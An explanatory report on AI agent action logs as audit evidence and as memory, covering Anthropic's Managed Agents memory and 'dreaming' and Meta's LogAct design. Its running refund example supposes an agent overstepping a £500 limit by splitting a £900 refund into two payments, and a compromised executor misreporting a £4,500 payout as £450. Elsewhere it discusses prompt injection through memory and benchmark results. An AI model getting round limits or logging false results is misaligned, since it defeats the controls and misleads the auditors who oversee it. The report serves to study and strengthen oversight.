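# AI agent action logs as audit evidence and as agent memory

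## What an agent action log records and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, to work through a task in many steps with little human help. An agent action log is the time-ordered record of its tool calls, their results and the decisions about those calls, whether made by people or set by rules. Engineers read these logs to find faults. Auditors read them to check whether an agent kept to its rules, as do investigators after something goes wrong. Developers now also feed records of earlier runs back to a model so that it can resume a task or avoid repeating a mistake. The same entry may therefore serve as both audit evidence and agent memory, but an entry that suits one use does not always suit the other.

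### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The harness, the software around the model, builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. Because the model only produces text, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model, which again returns a reply or a tool request. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, possibly after hundreds of calls.

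A model's context is the text it receives at each step. In Codex, each new prompt normally repeats the previous one word for word and adds the latest call and its output at the end, so even within a single run the model works from a kind of log. The context has a maximum size, and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The list includes an encrypted item, unreadable to the user, that holds the model's representation of the earlier conversation.

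The model's request is usually checked before it is executed. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial for Amazon's agent platform, puts this check in a gateway outside the agent's code. The gateway intercepts every tool call, allows or denies it, and logs the decision.

### Logs, transcripts and memory

People use "log" loosely for several records that this loop produces. The action log holds the calls, their results and the decisions. An enforcement record is the log entry for one decision, showing whether the system allowed a proposed action, denied it or sent it to a person, and under which rule. A transcript covers everything in one run, including the messages and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Agent memory is text stored from earlier runs that the harness places in the context of later ones. It can be a copy of the raw log (the original entries), but more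 often it is derived memory, meaning summaries or lessons that a model wrote from those entries. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) defines agent memory as "a compact record distilled from earlier interactions".

Commercial products separate some of these. Anthropic lets administrators export a stream of events from Cowork, an agent in its desktop app. The stream has entries for prompts, responses, tool results and permission decisions. By default, current versions send only metadata, and full session transcripts come through a separate interface.

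Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a real enforcement record. It logs each permission decision as an event with the time, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. A rejected call never produces a tool result, so anyone who counts only results will miss every denial. The call's arguments appear only if someone has turned them on. The source "config" can mean many things, including company policy, a permission the user gave earlier in the session, or a permission request that failed, and the event doesn't show which one applied.

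Gaps in agent action logs are common. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared logging approaches by where they observe the agent, what they keep and how they capture it. Some approaches cover whole runs, others cover single calls to models and tools, and a few follow messages between agents. Inputs, results and timings are widely available. Fewer approaches keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under, because someone has to deliberately expose that information and link it to the right action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers for much more, including reasoning traces that include the plans an agent rejected.

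Most of the approaches in the survey build logging into the agent's own software. This captures plenty of context but relies on the same software that is being observed. A smaller group logs from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. AgentSight, for example, uses probes in the system kernel and at the point where traffic is encrypted. Outside logging can capture activity that the agent's software never reported, but it gives less indication of why the activity happened. Wang and colleagues found only a few approaches that combine the two. Whoever sets up the logging has to choose carefully before the run, because later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that the log omitted.

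### A refused refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent may pay out up to £500 on its own, and anything above that needs a manager's approval. A customer returns a £900 television, the agent proposes the full refund, and the gateway denies it. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:14:07 UTC | Places the attempt before or after any approval |
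| Agent | refund-agent, version 3.2 | Identifies the software that made the request |
| User | clerk-17 | Identifies the employee the agent was working for |
| Action | issue_refund, order 4471, £900 | Gives the amount, without which nobody can check the limit |
| Rule | REF-2, version 4: above £500, manager's approval required | Fixes the rule in force that day |
| Decision | Denied | Records what the gateway decided |
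| Result | None; the tool did not run | Separates a blocked attempt from a payment |

*Structured Execution Log*, a design pattern for such records, groups the fields on what happened into an operational layer and those on who authorised it into a governance layer. The shop is invented, but Amazon's platform enforces rules very like this one. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which one named employee may process refunds under a $500 limit and the system denies anything that no policy permits. (The page's description sets the limit at "$500 or less", while its code permits only amounts below 500. An entry that names the exact rule and version would settle which of them applied.)

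An auditor learns from the entry that the agent tried to pay out £900 and that the control stopped it. A later agent handling another expensive return may find the same entry in its memory. It could conclude that large refunds need approval and ask a manager, or it could conclude that a £900 refund is blocked but a £450 one would go through, and split the refund into two payments of £450.

Splitting the refund would probably work under a rule like Amazon's. AWS explains that the engine evaluates each policy independently, using only the user, the action, the resource and the details attached to that request. The example policy doesn't add up the refunds on an order, so the log would show two separate refunds, each allowed and paid. They would look like evasion only to someone who also had the record of the earlier denial. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly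 the same situation, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log omits the block, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or getting around the policy.

The outcome would not show the difference either, because the customer ends up with £900 whether a manager approved the payment or the agent split it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that pass-or-fail results hide how an agent reached them. The failures found in logs included agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

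### Four tests of evidence

Whether a log can serve as evidence depends on four properties. It should be complete, with an entry for every event it is supposed to cover, and its entries should be unaltered since they were written, attributable to a source, and accurate. A log can have one of these properties and lack another. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) illustrates that a record can be intact but false, and that a log with an outside timestamp can still lack an event that somebody suppressed.

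Brömme measures a log's completeness as coverage, C = M/N, where N is the number of events the log must contain and M is the number of those with a validated entry. If the gateway's own counter shows 200 refund requests in November and the log has entries for 194 of them, C is 0.97 and six requests are missing. N must come from a source other than the log. Otherwise a missing entry would be left out of both N and M, and an auditor would find 194 out of 194. Even a C of 1 proves only that the log contains the expected events, since the agent may have acted by a route that nobody thought to list.

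Denied actions can be hard to confirm from other records. If an agent's refund goes through, the payment company also has a record of it, but if the refund is denied, the enforcement record may be the only evidence that the agent tried to issue it.

Technology helps most with detecting alteration. A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes to it, and a common way to achieve this is a hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before. Hash chains protect only what is already in the log. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows a distinction from auditing standards between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record includes all of them. Signing every entry does not establish completeness, because some events may never have been logged.

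Attribution matters because some writers of log entries have more reason or opportunity to get things wrong. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent emails a file to a press address, and its own log contains a confirmation from an employee in the chat window. The mail gateway's log confirms the delivery. But the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorisation server, and that server's log, which is complete for the period, has none for this email, so the firm's claim is false. An auditor with only the agent's log might well have mistaken the chat confirmation for an approval. The record should therefore include each entry's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, when, and from which source.

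Truth is the hardest of the four to secure. If the refund agent logs "manager approved" because the customer's message claimed it, the log may contain an intact entry, correctly attributed to the agent, for an approval that never happened. Brömme therefore treats an agent's report on its own actions as useful but insufficient. The practical remedy is to compare records from different systems, as in the email case, although even three matching logs cannot establish what the person who clicked "approve" understood.

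An auditor often cannot confirm or refute a claim about what an agent did. One example is the claim that no refund above £500 went out without approval in November. Under the scheme that Zhao proposes, one authenticated exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every refund and that each one conformed. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if the relevant entries all lack a field that the rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. A log that leaves out arguments, as Claude Code's does by default, therefore cannot be used to determine whether an agent respected a limit on amounts.

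### What makes a good memory

The practice of giving a model its past attempts dates back at least to *Reflexion* (2023). In that system, one model attempted a task, another scored the attempt, and a third wrote a short reflection that went into memory for the next try. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent fails a coding problem three times, stores the lesson that it keeps forgetting the case of an empty input list, and checks for that case on its next attempt.

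The lesson about the empty list is useful as memory but weak as evidence. It is relevant to the task and short, so it takes up little space in the context and costs little to process. It omits the dates, the code and the three separate failures, which lets the agent apply it to other problems but prevents an auditor from checking it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because many episodes with sources collapse into one summary without any. Adding citations to the summary only partly helps. *Memory Is a Derivation* points out that the citations a writer supplies may cover only some of the history behind a memory, so a valid lesson can look unsupported.

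Memory should also be current. If the shop raises its limit to £1,000 in January, an agent that still relies on the November denial will ask managers for approvals that are no longer required. The denial is still equally good evidence, because it records the rule in force at the time. The shop can delete it from a separate memory file without harm, but deleting it from the log would make the log incomplete.

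In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supports a conclusion, and note that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. An investigator who wants to know why an agent split a refund therefore needs to know what was in its memory at the time, including anything false.

Shortening a log can also cause problems for the agent. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, observe that a system usually writes its summaries before anyone knows which details a future question will require, so a summary can omit a crucial one, such as an allergy. In the refund case, the summary could omit the manager. "Refunds above £500 fail" is accurate but incomplete, and it makes splitting the refund the obvious next step. Zhu and colleagues' system keeps an unchangeable raw log beneath the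 summaries and consults it only when a summary seems insufficient. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, the system was slightly less accurate than reading the raw log every time (0.851 against 0.873), but it used 54.1% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

Details added for the auditor can also help an agent get around a limit. The refund entry states the exact limit because nobody could check the decision without it, but an agent inclined to split refunds can use the same figure to keep each one under the limit.

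## Anthropic's Managed Agents, where session logs become memory

Managed Agents is a hosted service that runs agents for customers who build on Anthropic's Claude models. It launched in beta on 8 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic added stored memory on 23 April and "dreaming", a job that reads the logs of past runs and turns them into memory, on 6 May. Anthropic therefore supplies both the log and the memory, and its documentation shows fairly precisely how text moves from one to the other.

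### A log that survives a crash

At first the harness, the log and the workspace for Claude's code shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the log was lost. Engineers also struggled to find out why a run had stalled. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, they had to open the container to investigate, which often held the user's data.

The design Anthropic published in April 2026 separates these parts. The session is an append-only log of everything that happened in a run, so software adds new entries at the end and doesn't change old ones. Claude's code runs in a sandbox, a separate environment where it cannot reach the access tokens for outside services.

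While an agent works, the harness writes events to the session with a function called emitEvent. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one starts with wake, fetches the log with getSession and resumes from the last event, so nothing in the old harness needs to be preserved. The split also cut the median wait for a first token by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container that it might never use.

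The post doesn't explain what happens if the harness crashes after a tool has acted but before the result reaches the log. For example, a refund could go through while the last logged event shows only the request. A new harness that repeated the call might then pay the customer twice. An auditor who finds a call without a result should check the payment company's records before concluding that no refund was made.

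Keeping the log outside the sandbox partly protects it from the agent, because a faulty or malicious script in the sandbox has no log file to edit. But the harness writes the entries, and Anthropic runs the harness and stores the log. The post describes no hash chain or signature that would let an outsider check for later changes, so a customer has to trust Anthropic that the log is unaltered.

### What the model sees, and what compaction removes

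The session can grow much longer than the model's context. The harness uses another function, getEvents, to fetch part of the log by position, such as the events since it last stopped reading or the few before a particular action. It can then transform those events before passing them to the model, for instance by rearranging them or removing old tool results.

Anthropic keeps the editing in the harness because it expects to change the editing often, and the log can stay the same when it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, and the resets became useless.

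An auditor may therefore see events in the log that were not in the model's context when it acted. If the harness removed an old denial from the context before the agent tried the refund again, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent knowingly repeated a blocked action.

In compaction, the most drastic kind of editing, a model writes a summary of its context and the harness removes the original messages to make room. The loss is permanent unless someone has stored the originals, because many histories can produce the same summary. Suppose the refund agent from the previous section asked for £900, then £700, then £550, and the gateway denied all three. "The refund on order 4471 needs a manager's approval" would be a fair summary, but it would be just as fair if the agent had asked once and stopped. An auditor with only the summary could not tell whether the agent had probed the limit.

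Managed Agents avoids this loss by leaving the original events in the session, but its compaction event doesn't contain the summary that the model works from afterwards. According to *Events*, Anthropic's reference for the log's entries, that event has only an identifier and a time. An auditor can see that compaction took place and can read what came before it. The event for the model's thinking also has only an identifier and a time. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* says that developers and administrators can view thinking in the web console, but for some models, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning.

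Customers who run their own harness are responsible for keeping the original messages. Since September 2026, they have been able to request a signed summary through Anthropic's main API and send it in later requests in place of those messages.

### Memory stores

A new session starts with an empty context, and nothing carries over from the last one unless the developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text files that appears to the agent as a folder. The harness adds a note to the agent's instructions on where to find the files. The agent reads and edits them with its ordinary file tools, so these actions also appear in the session log. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* lists limits of eight stores per session and 10,000 memories per store, up from 2,000 in June 2026.

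Agents can write to a store by default, but developers can make it read-only so that the file system rejects writes. The default is convenient but risky, because text that an attacker gets into one session can end up in the store, where later sessions would read it "as trusted memory" (Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, June 2026 version). A read-only store suits things like the shop's refund policy, which the refund agent has no reason to edit.

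Each change to a memory creates a new version, and the old one stays in the history. Anthropic's *Redact a Memory Version* describes how each change is attributed to a user, a service account, an API key (the credential a program uses) or a session. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says developers can tell "which agent and session a memory came from". These records identify the writer of a memory, but the information may have come from elsewhere. If the refund agent saves a customer's false claim that a manager approved a payment, an auditor has to open that session's log to find out that the claim came from the customer.

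Managed Agents has no restore function for memories, so a developer rolls one back by fetching an old version and saving its text as a new version. The mistaken text stays in the history along with the correction. An auditor would want this record, but the correction doesn't undo what sessions have already done based on the mistake.

Developers can redact an old version of a memory, for example because it contains a password or a user has asked for deletion. Redaction removes the version's text, file path, size and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text), but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Without the hash, someone who exported a copy before the redaction can no longer check it against the store. A developer cannot redact the current version of a memory without first replacing or deleting it.

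Anthropic also keeps memory versions for only 30 days after they are written, although it keeps the recent versions of a memory still in use for longer. This period is separate from the 30-day data retention that Anthropic requires for some of its newest models. If an agent saves a bad lesson, acts on it and then deletes it, an investigator who arrives six weeks later may find no trace in the store unless someone exported the versions. In June the documentation stated that versions outlive a deleted memory "so the audit trail stays complete". By November it said only that the trail also covers deleted memories, subject to the retention period. The newer wording is more accurate, especially since deleting a whole store also deletes its versions.

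### How dreaming works

Agents save notes as they go, usually without seeing what other sessions have saved. Over time a store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Dreaming is meant to clean this up and to find patterns that no single session would reveal, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) contrasts it with compaction, which works within one conversation. Anthropic's *Dreams*, which still labels the feature a research preview, describes the following steps:

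1. A developer chooses one existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, picks a model to do the work, and can add instructions about what to focus on, what to preserve and how to organise the result.
2. The system clones the store, leaving the original as it was.
3. The model reads the memories alongside the session transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights.
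4. After anything from a few minutes to a few hours, the job finishes with a new store. If it fails or someone cancels it, the unfinished store remains available for inspection.
5. The developer attaches the new store to future sessions, or discards it.

Merging five notes about five denied refunds into one sentence could hide from an auditor that all five came from the same clerk. Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value assumes that the new value is right, which it usually will be. But if a fault in the payment system let one £800 refund through, a dream could record the fault as the new policy.

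Dreaming preserves more provenance than most ways of summarising. The record of each dream lists the input store and sessions, the model, the instructions and the times. Each dream also runs as its own session, and the transcript remains available afterwards, so an auditor can see what the model read and wrote. But the documentation doesn't describe a link from an individual memory to the session it came from, so someone who doubts a sentence in the new store may have to search up to 100 transcripts, using the dream's own transcript as a guide.

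### Human review or automatic adoption

Anthropic's announcement of dreaming, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), says customers can either let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. Since a dream always writes to a separate store, updating automatically presumably means that the customer's software attaches the new store to the next sessions before anyone has read it. Sessions already running are unaffected, because developers can attach a store only when they create a session.

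A reviewer can compare the old and new stores to see which entries have changed or disappeared. Checking whether a new lesson is true takes much longer, because the evidence is in the transcripts. Some lessons, such as "Refunds below £500 go through without approval", are harmful even though they are true and would pass any check against the log, so the reviewer also has to think about what an agent might do with them.

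Automatic adoption saves this work, but a mistake then reaches every session that uses the store before anyone can spot it. Automatic adoption seems reasonable for notes on file formats but hard to justify for notes on payments or permissions. Either way, the original store still exists, so a customer who discovers a problem can go back to it unless someone has deleted it. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original after switching to the new store, and archiving is clearly better for a customer who may need the evidence.

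### The sixfold figure from Harvey

The best-known evidence that dreaming helps comes from Harvey, which makes software for law firms. Its agents draft long legal documents, and with dreaming they remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. According to Anthropic, completion rates "went up ~6x in their tests".

This is a customer's own result in a product announcement. The announcement gives no details of the test, such as how many tasks there were, what counted as completing one, which model the agents used, or whether Harvey compared dreaming with ordinary memory or with no memory. If the agents were tested on tasks from the same sessions they had dreamed about, some of the gain could come from having seen the problems before.

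A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means that the agents originally completed at most about 17% of the tasks. A few notes on how to open a difficult file type could plausibly make a huge difference to agents that fail that often. The notes would probably make much less difference to an agent that already completes 80% of its tasks, since even a perfect completion rate would be an improvement of only a quarter.

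Other customers have reported gains from memory without mentioning dreaming. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, 30% faster verification. Anthropic published both figures when it launched memory, again without describing the tests. Agents plausibly do better when they can remember what went wrong last time, but none of these numbers measures whether the memories were accurate or whether agents that used them kept to their rules.

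### The refused refund, from log to memory

Suppose the shop moves its refund agent to Managed Agents. Its refund function would probably be a custom tool, which runs in the shop's own software. On 12 November the agent calls the tool to refund £900 on order 4471. The shop's software applies its rule, refuses to pay and returns a message with the reason. The session log now contains the call, with the amount and the time, followed by the shop's reply.

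Anthropic's permission system doesn't apply to the shop's custom tool. According to *Permission policies*, the system covers built-in tools and tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside services. The log records whether each call to those tools was allowed, denied or sent to a person, but events for custom tools have no such field. If the shop replies only "error", the session log contains no proper enforcement record, and an auditor has to get the rule and its version from the shop's own systems.

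If the shop connected the tool through MCP instead, it could use a policy called "auto", which Anthropic added in September 2026. Anthropic's server then evaluates each call individually, taking the agent's earlier calls into account. It might detect a second £450 refund on the same order, which Amazon's rule engine would not. The log entry for a denial would be vague, though, because the only reason code so far is "high_risk", which doesn't show an auditor what limit the agent exceeded.

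In other sessions over the next two weeks, a £620 refund fails, then goes through after a manager approves it, and a £450 refund goes through immediately. At the end of the month, the shop runs a dream over these sessions and a memory store that holds two overlapping notes about denials. The new store might contain the sentence "Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval, so ask before issuing one", or it might contain "Refunds above £500 fail, but £450 works". Both fit the transcripts, but the second omits that a manager can approve the larger refunds.

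The shop can try to influence this with its instructions, for example by asking the model to record the approval route whenever it mentions a limit and to keep the date, order number and rule for every denial. Anthropic allows instructions about what to preserve and which conventions to follow, but it warns that commands to change a specific line generally have no effect. To fix an individual sentence, the shop should edit the new store directly.

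After the shop raises its limit in January and a few larger refunds go through, the next dream should replace £500 with the new figure. The old limit then remains only in the earlier store, its versions and the November logs.

### What is left if someone deletes the session

In December, an auditor investigating a split refund can reconstruct a good deal of what happened, but much of that depends on whether the November session still exists.

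| Question | If the session exists | If someone has deleted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agent request on 12 November? | The log has the amount, order and time | Only the shop's own records or an export can show this |
| Why did the shop refuse? | The log has the shop's reply, which may name the rule | Again, only the shop's records or an export |
| Which session saved the first note about the denial? | The version names it, and its log shows why | The version names a session that is gone |
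| What did the memory say in December? | The store has the text and its recent versions | The same, because the store is unaffected |
| Did the December agent read it? | The December session's log shows the file it opened | The same, as long as the December session exists |

A customer can delete a session with one call, as long as it isn't running. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, this permanently removes the session's record, events, sandbox and any files it produced. Memory stores are independent, so the lesson about refunds remains and later agents continue to act on it, but nobody can check it against the session it came from. The shop could end up with a memory that "£450 works" and no way to tell whether that came from a legitimate small refund or from an earlier agent that split a large one.

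Deleting a session while a dream is reading it makes the dream fail. According to the June version of Anthropic's *Dreams*, archiving the session also made the dream fail, but the current list of errors mentions only deletion. The documentation describes nothing to stop a customer from waiting until the dream has finished and then deleting every session it used.

Some of the deleted text may survive in the dream's own transcript, since that is a separate session and shows what the model read. An auditor might be able to recover the £900 request from there. But if a customer asked the shop to erase their data, the shop would have to search the dream's transcript and the memory store as well as the original session.

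Archiving is the safer way to close a session because it blocks new events and keeps the history. An organization that needs to delete sessions can download the events first. Deletion sends one last event to any program following the session, which includes an identifier and a time but not who deleted the session or why.

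## Meta's LogAct, where one shared log runs, checks and records the agent

Anthropic's harness writes events to the session log as the work happens, so a badly timed crash can leave a refund paid with no result on record. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a research design that Meta published in April 2026, uses the log to control the work as well as record it. It splits an agent into separate programs that communicate through one shared log. No action runs until the log holds both the proposed action and a decision to allow it. Auditors can read this log afterwards, and the agent and other agents can read it during the work.

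### Writing the action down first

Databases have worked this way for decades, using a method called write-ahead logging. A database records each change in its log before it alters the stored data. If the machine fails halfway, the database reads the log when it restarts and either finishes the change or reverses it, so a bank transfer doesn't stay half done.

Agents can copy a database's practice of writing the record first more easily than its method of recovery. A database can reverse a change because every change has a fixed form, but an agent's action may be any code the model has written, and usually nobody has defined how to undo it. The agent also acts on outside systems, such as a payment service, that nobody can restore from a backup. LogAct therefore writes the record first but leaves recovery to a model that reads the record and works out what to do.

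The extra writing takes little time compared with waiting for the model. When an agent wrote, compiled and ran a tiny program, the log grew by about 80 KB in 30 seconds, and 70 KB of that was the agent's starting instructions.

### One refund, entry by entry

LogAct has four components. The Driver prompts the model and turns its reply into an "intention", LogAct's term for a proposed action. Voters check the intention, using either fixed rules or another model. The Decider applies a policy to their votes, such as "one vote in favour is enough", and the Executor carries out what the Decider has approved. Each component may write and read only certain types of entry. For the shop's £900 refund, the log would look like this:

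| Entry type | In the refund case | Who writes it | Who reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail | The clerk asks for a refund on order 4471 | People and other agents | Driver |
| Inference output | The model's reply | Driver | Driver, optionally Voters |
| Intention | Refund £900 on order 4471 | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Against, because the amount is above £500 | Voters | Decider, optionally other Voters |
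| Commit | None | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | The refund may not go ahead | Decider | Driver |
| Result | None, because nothing ran | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Which votes a commit requires | Administrators | All components |

The abort goes back to the Driver, which prompts the model again with the refusal in its context, so an enforcement record becomes an input to the agent's next decision within seconds. But the Driver doesn't read votes. If the reason for the refusal appears only in the vote, an auditor can see that the amount was too high, while the model is told only that the shop refused the refund. Given the reason, the agent might ask a manager, or it might split the refund.

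LogAct also sets access rights by entry type, which helps show which component wrote an entry. Only Voters may write votes, so code running in the Executor cannot approve its own next action as long as the permissions hold. In Anthropic's design, one harness writes the whole log. LogAct records policy changes in the same ordered log as actions, so an auditor can tell which policy applied when the Decider refused the £900.

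The table shows the default read permissions, but the model-based Voter that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested also read the user's request and the results of earlier actions. A Voter needs that history to detect a second £450 refund on the same order, but the results can contain text from an attacker, which gives the attacker a way to influence the Voter.

### Consistency and safety

The paper defines two properties that are easy to confuse. Let L = ⟨I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ⟩ be the committed intentions in order. Let E₀ be the initial state of the part of the world that the agent can change, and let Eₖ be its state after the Executor has supposedly carried out the first k intentions.

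- **Consistency:** for every k up to n, Eₖ is the state that a faithful execution of I₁ to Iₖ would have produced from E₀. In plain words, the world looks as it should if the Executor did exactly what the log says.
- **Safety:** let S be a set of rules about the state of the world. The log is safe if faithfully executing the first k intentions gives a state that satisfies S, for every k. In plain words, no committed action would break a rule.

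Whether the log counts as safe depends on what would happen if the Executor followed its instructions, so the log can be safe even when the Executor did something else. Suppose earlier code has altered the Executor. It receives a commit for a £450 refund, pays out £4,500 and writes "£450 paid" as the result. The log still counts as safe because every committed action obeys the shop's rules, but the result it records is false. Since the Executor wrote that result itself, only an outside record, such as the payment company's, can expose the false entry.

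Voters can also make mistakes, or enforce a rule that only approximates the one the shop wants. Balakrishnan and colleagues write S̃ for the rules that the Voters enforce. The shop may want its £500 limit to cover each order, while its Voter, like Amazon's rule engine, checks each refund separately. Two £450 refunds on one order then satisfy S̃ but violate S. The log records both payments accurately, so consistency holds and an auditor can find the problem by adding them up. The researchers call this kind of failure "the benign, common case", though they acknowledge that a badly wrong S̃ could let an agent delete an entire production system.

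In the worst case, the Executor takes control of the Voters or the Decider. The log could then list the agent's actions accurately, but the approvals recorded with them would be worthless. To prevent this, the design runs the Voters and the Decider on separate infrastructure under separate identities. In the experiments, the Voters and the Decider ran in separate processes, but the Driver shared a process with the Executor. Bad code in the Executor might therefore have been able to forge the model's replies or its intentions, although a forged intention would still have needed approval.

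These definitions assume at first that only the agent changes the world. In a shop, though, a clerk might refund the same order by hand after a Voter has checked it and before the Executor pays. The paper therefore weakens both properties. Each action must carry out its intention in whatever state the Executor finds, and must not turn a state that satisfies the rules into one that breaks them. To ensure this, a Voter can check that the proposed code looks up the total already refunded and makes the payment in one indivisible step. If the Voter only looked up the total itself, the figure may be out of date by the time the Executor pays.

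### A commit without a result

If the Executor crashes during a refund, the log contains a commit but no result. When the Executor restarts, it writes a special result entry to report the restart instead of automatically retrying the refund, and the Driver passes this entry to the model. The model then proposes actions to inspect the log and the payment system, and possibly to complete or reverse the refund. These proposals go through the Voters like any others. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't promise that this process will always restore a clean state, because it relies on a model's reasoning.

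When a Driver is restarted, the new Driver first writes a policy entry that disqualifies the old one, because two Drivers working at once could each propose the same refund. If that entry is at position 9 in the log and the old Driver's intention is at position 10, every component must ignore the intention. An auditor who reads only intentions and results could mistake that intention for a live request.

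Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much logging actions in advance helps after a crash. Xu built an agent runtime separate from LogAct, deliberately interrupted it, and compared its ledger of actions with an independent record of what the target system had done. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, all built from 24 constructed cases. In one version of the runtime, Xu removed the ledger's advance and completion entries along with related safeguards. In all 170 applicable trials of that version, the action took effect but the ledger had no final record of it. This never happened in the full version.

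Another version kept the ledger but didn't check the target system after a crash. It never repeated an action in the trials where Xu could tell whether it had, but it left the outcome uncertain in all 100 crashes that came just after an action took effect. The full version, which did check, resolved all 100. An investigator can use an entry written before an action to identify what to look for, but has to check the target system to confirm whether the action happened.

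Xu's full version had about a seventh of the throughput of the simplest one. This is consistent with LogAct's low overhead, because Xu replayed saved model replies, so there were no slow model calls to hide the time spent logging. Availability also fell when Xu made writes to the evidence store fail. The full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it marks an action as complete only if there is evidence.

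The log should at least record this uncertainty. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends logging any call with side effects before it runs and, after a crash, filling in a missing result with "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A call that never started should be marked "not run" instead, although Joshi's own harness doesn't yet do this after a crash. L3M, an agent runtime from Amazon, also stores the record authorising an action before the action runs. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) say in *L3M* that this recovers the conversation, but that someone may still have to reconcile it with the outside world.

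### Blocking attacks on AgentDojo

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct's Voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent office-style tasks and tests it against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions to do something else in the material the agent reads. The benchmark measures how often the attacks succeed and, in runs without attacks, how often the agent completes the user's task. The main tests used an unnamed model from 2024.

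| Set-up | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed without attacks | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 model, no defence | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| With a rule-based Voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| With rule-based and model-based Voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no defence | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rules stopped every unwanted action. The 1.4% of attacks that still succeeded only needed the agent to give a certain reply, so there was no intention for a Voter to block. But the rules also stopped so much legitimate work that the share of tasks completed fell by almost 32 percentage points.

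The second Voter recovered most of that loss. It used the same 2024 model, and the Decider committed an action if either Voter approved it. LogAct called the second Voter only when the rules had rejected an action, which limited the increase in token use to 13% over running with no defence. The second Voter could therefore overturn a rejection but could not block an action the rules had allowed.

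Letting a model overrule the rules seems risky, since nearly half the attacks fooled the same model when it acted as the agent. The attack success rate still stayed at 1.4%, perhaps because the Voter had a narrower job and its prompt told it to look out for injected instructions. But AgentDojo is older than LogAct, so its attacks weren't written to persuade a Voter, and an attacker who knew about the override would probably target it.

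The biggest weakness is that the team tested the rules on AgentDojo, the same benchmark used to write them. A model had read the undefended agent's runs there and written the rules from what it found. The 1.4% result therefore mostly shows that the rules fit the attacks they came from, and the team itself calls it unsurprising. A fair test would have used attacks that the rule-writing model had never seen. The method is still quite promising as a way of turning old logs into controls.

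Good scores on AgentDojo may also not carry over to other benchmarks. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign, a different kind of defence, let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and more than four times that share on a newer benchmark.

The age of the model matters too, since the newer model in Meta's test resisted every attack without LogAct. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found the same for two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, in a small test of 20 attack pairs per condition. *aiAuthZ* then added a strict list of permitted actions. Every attack had already failed without the list, so it stopped no additional ones, but it cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

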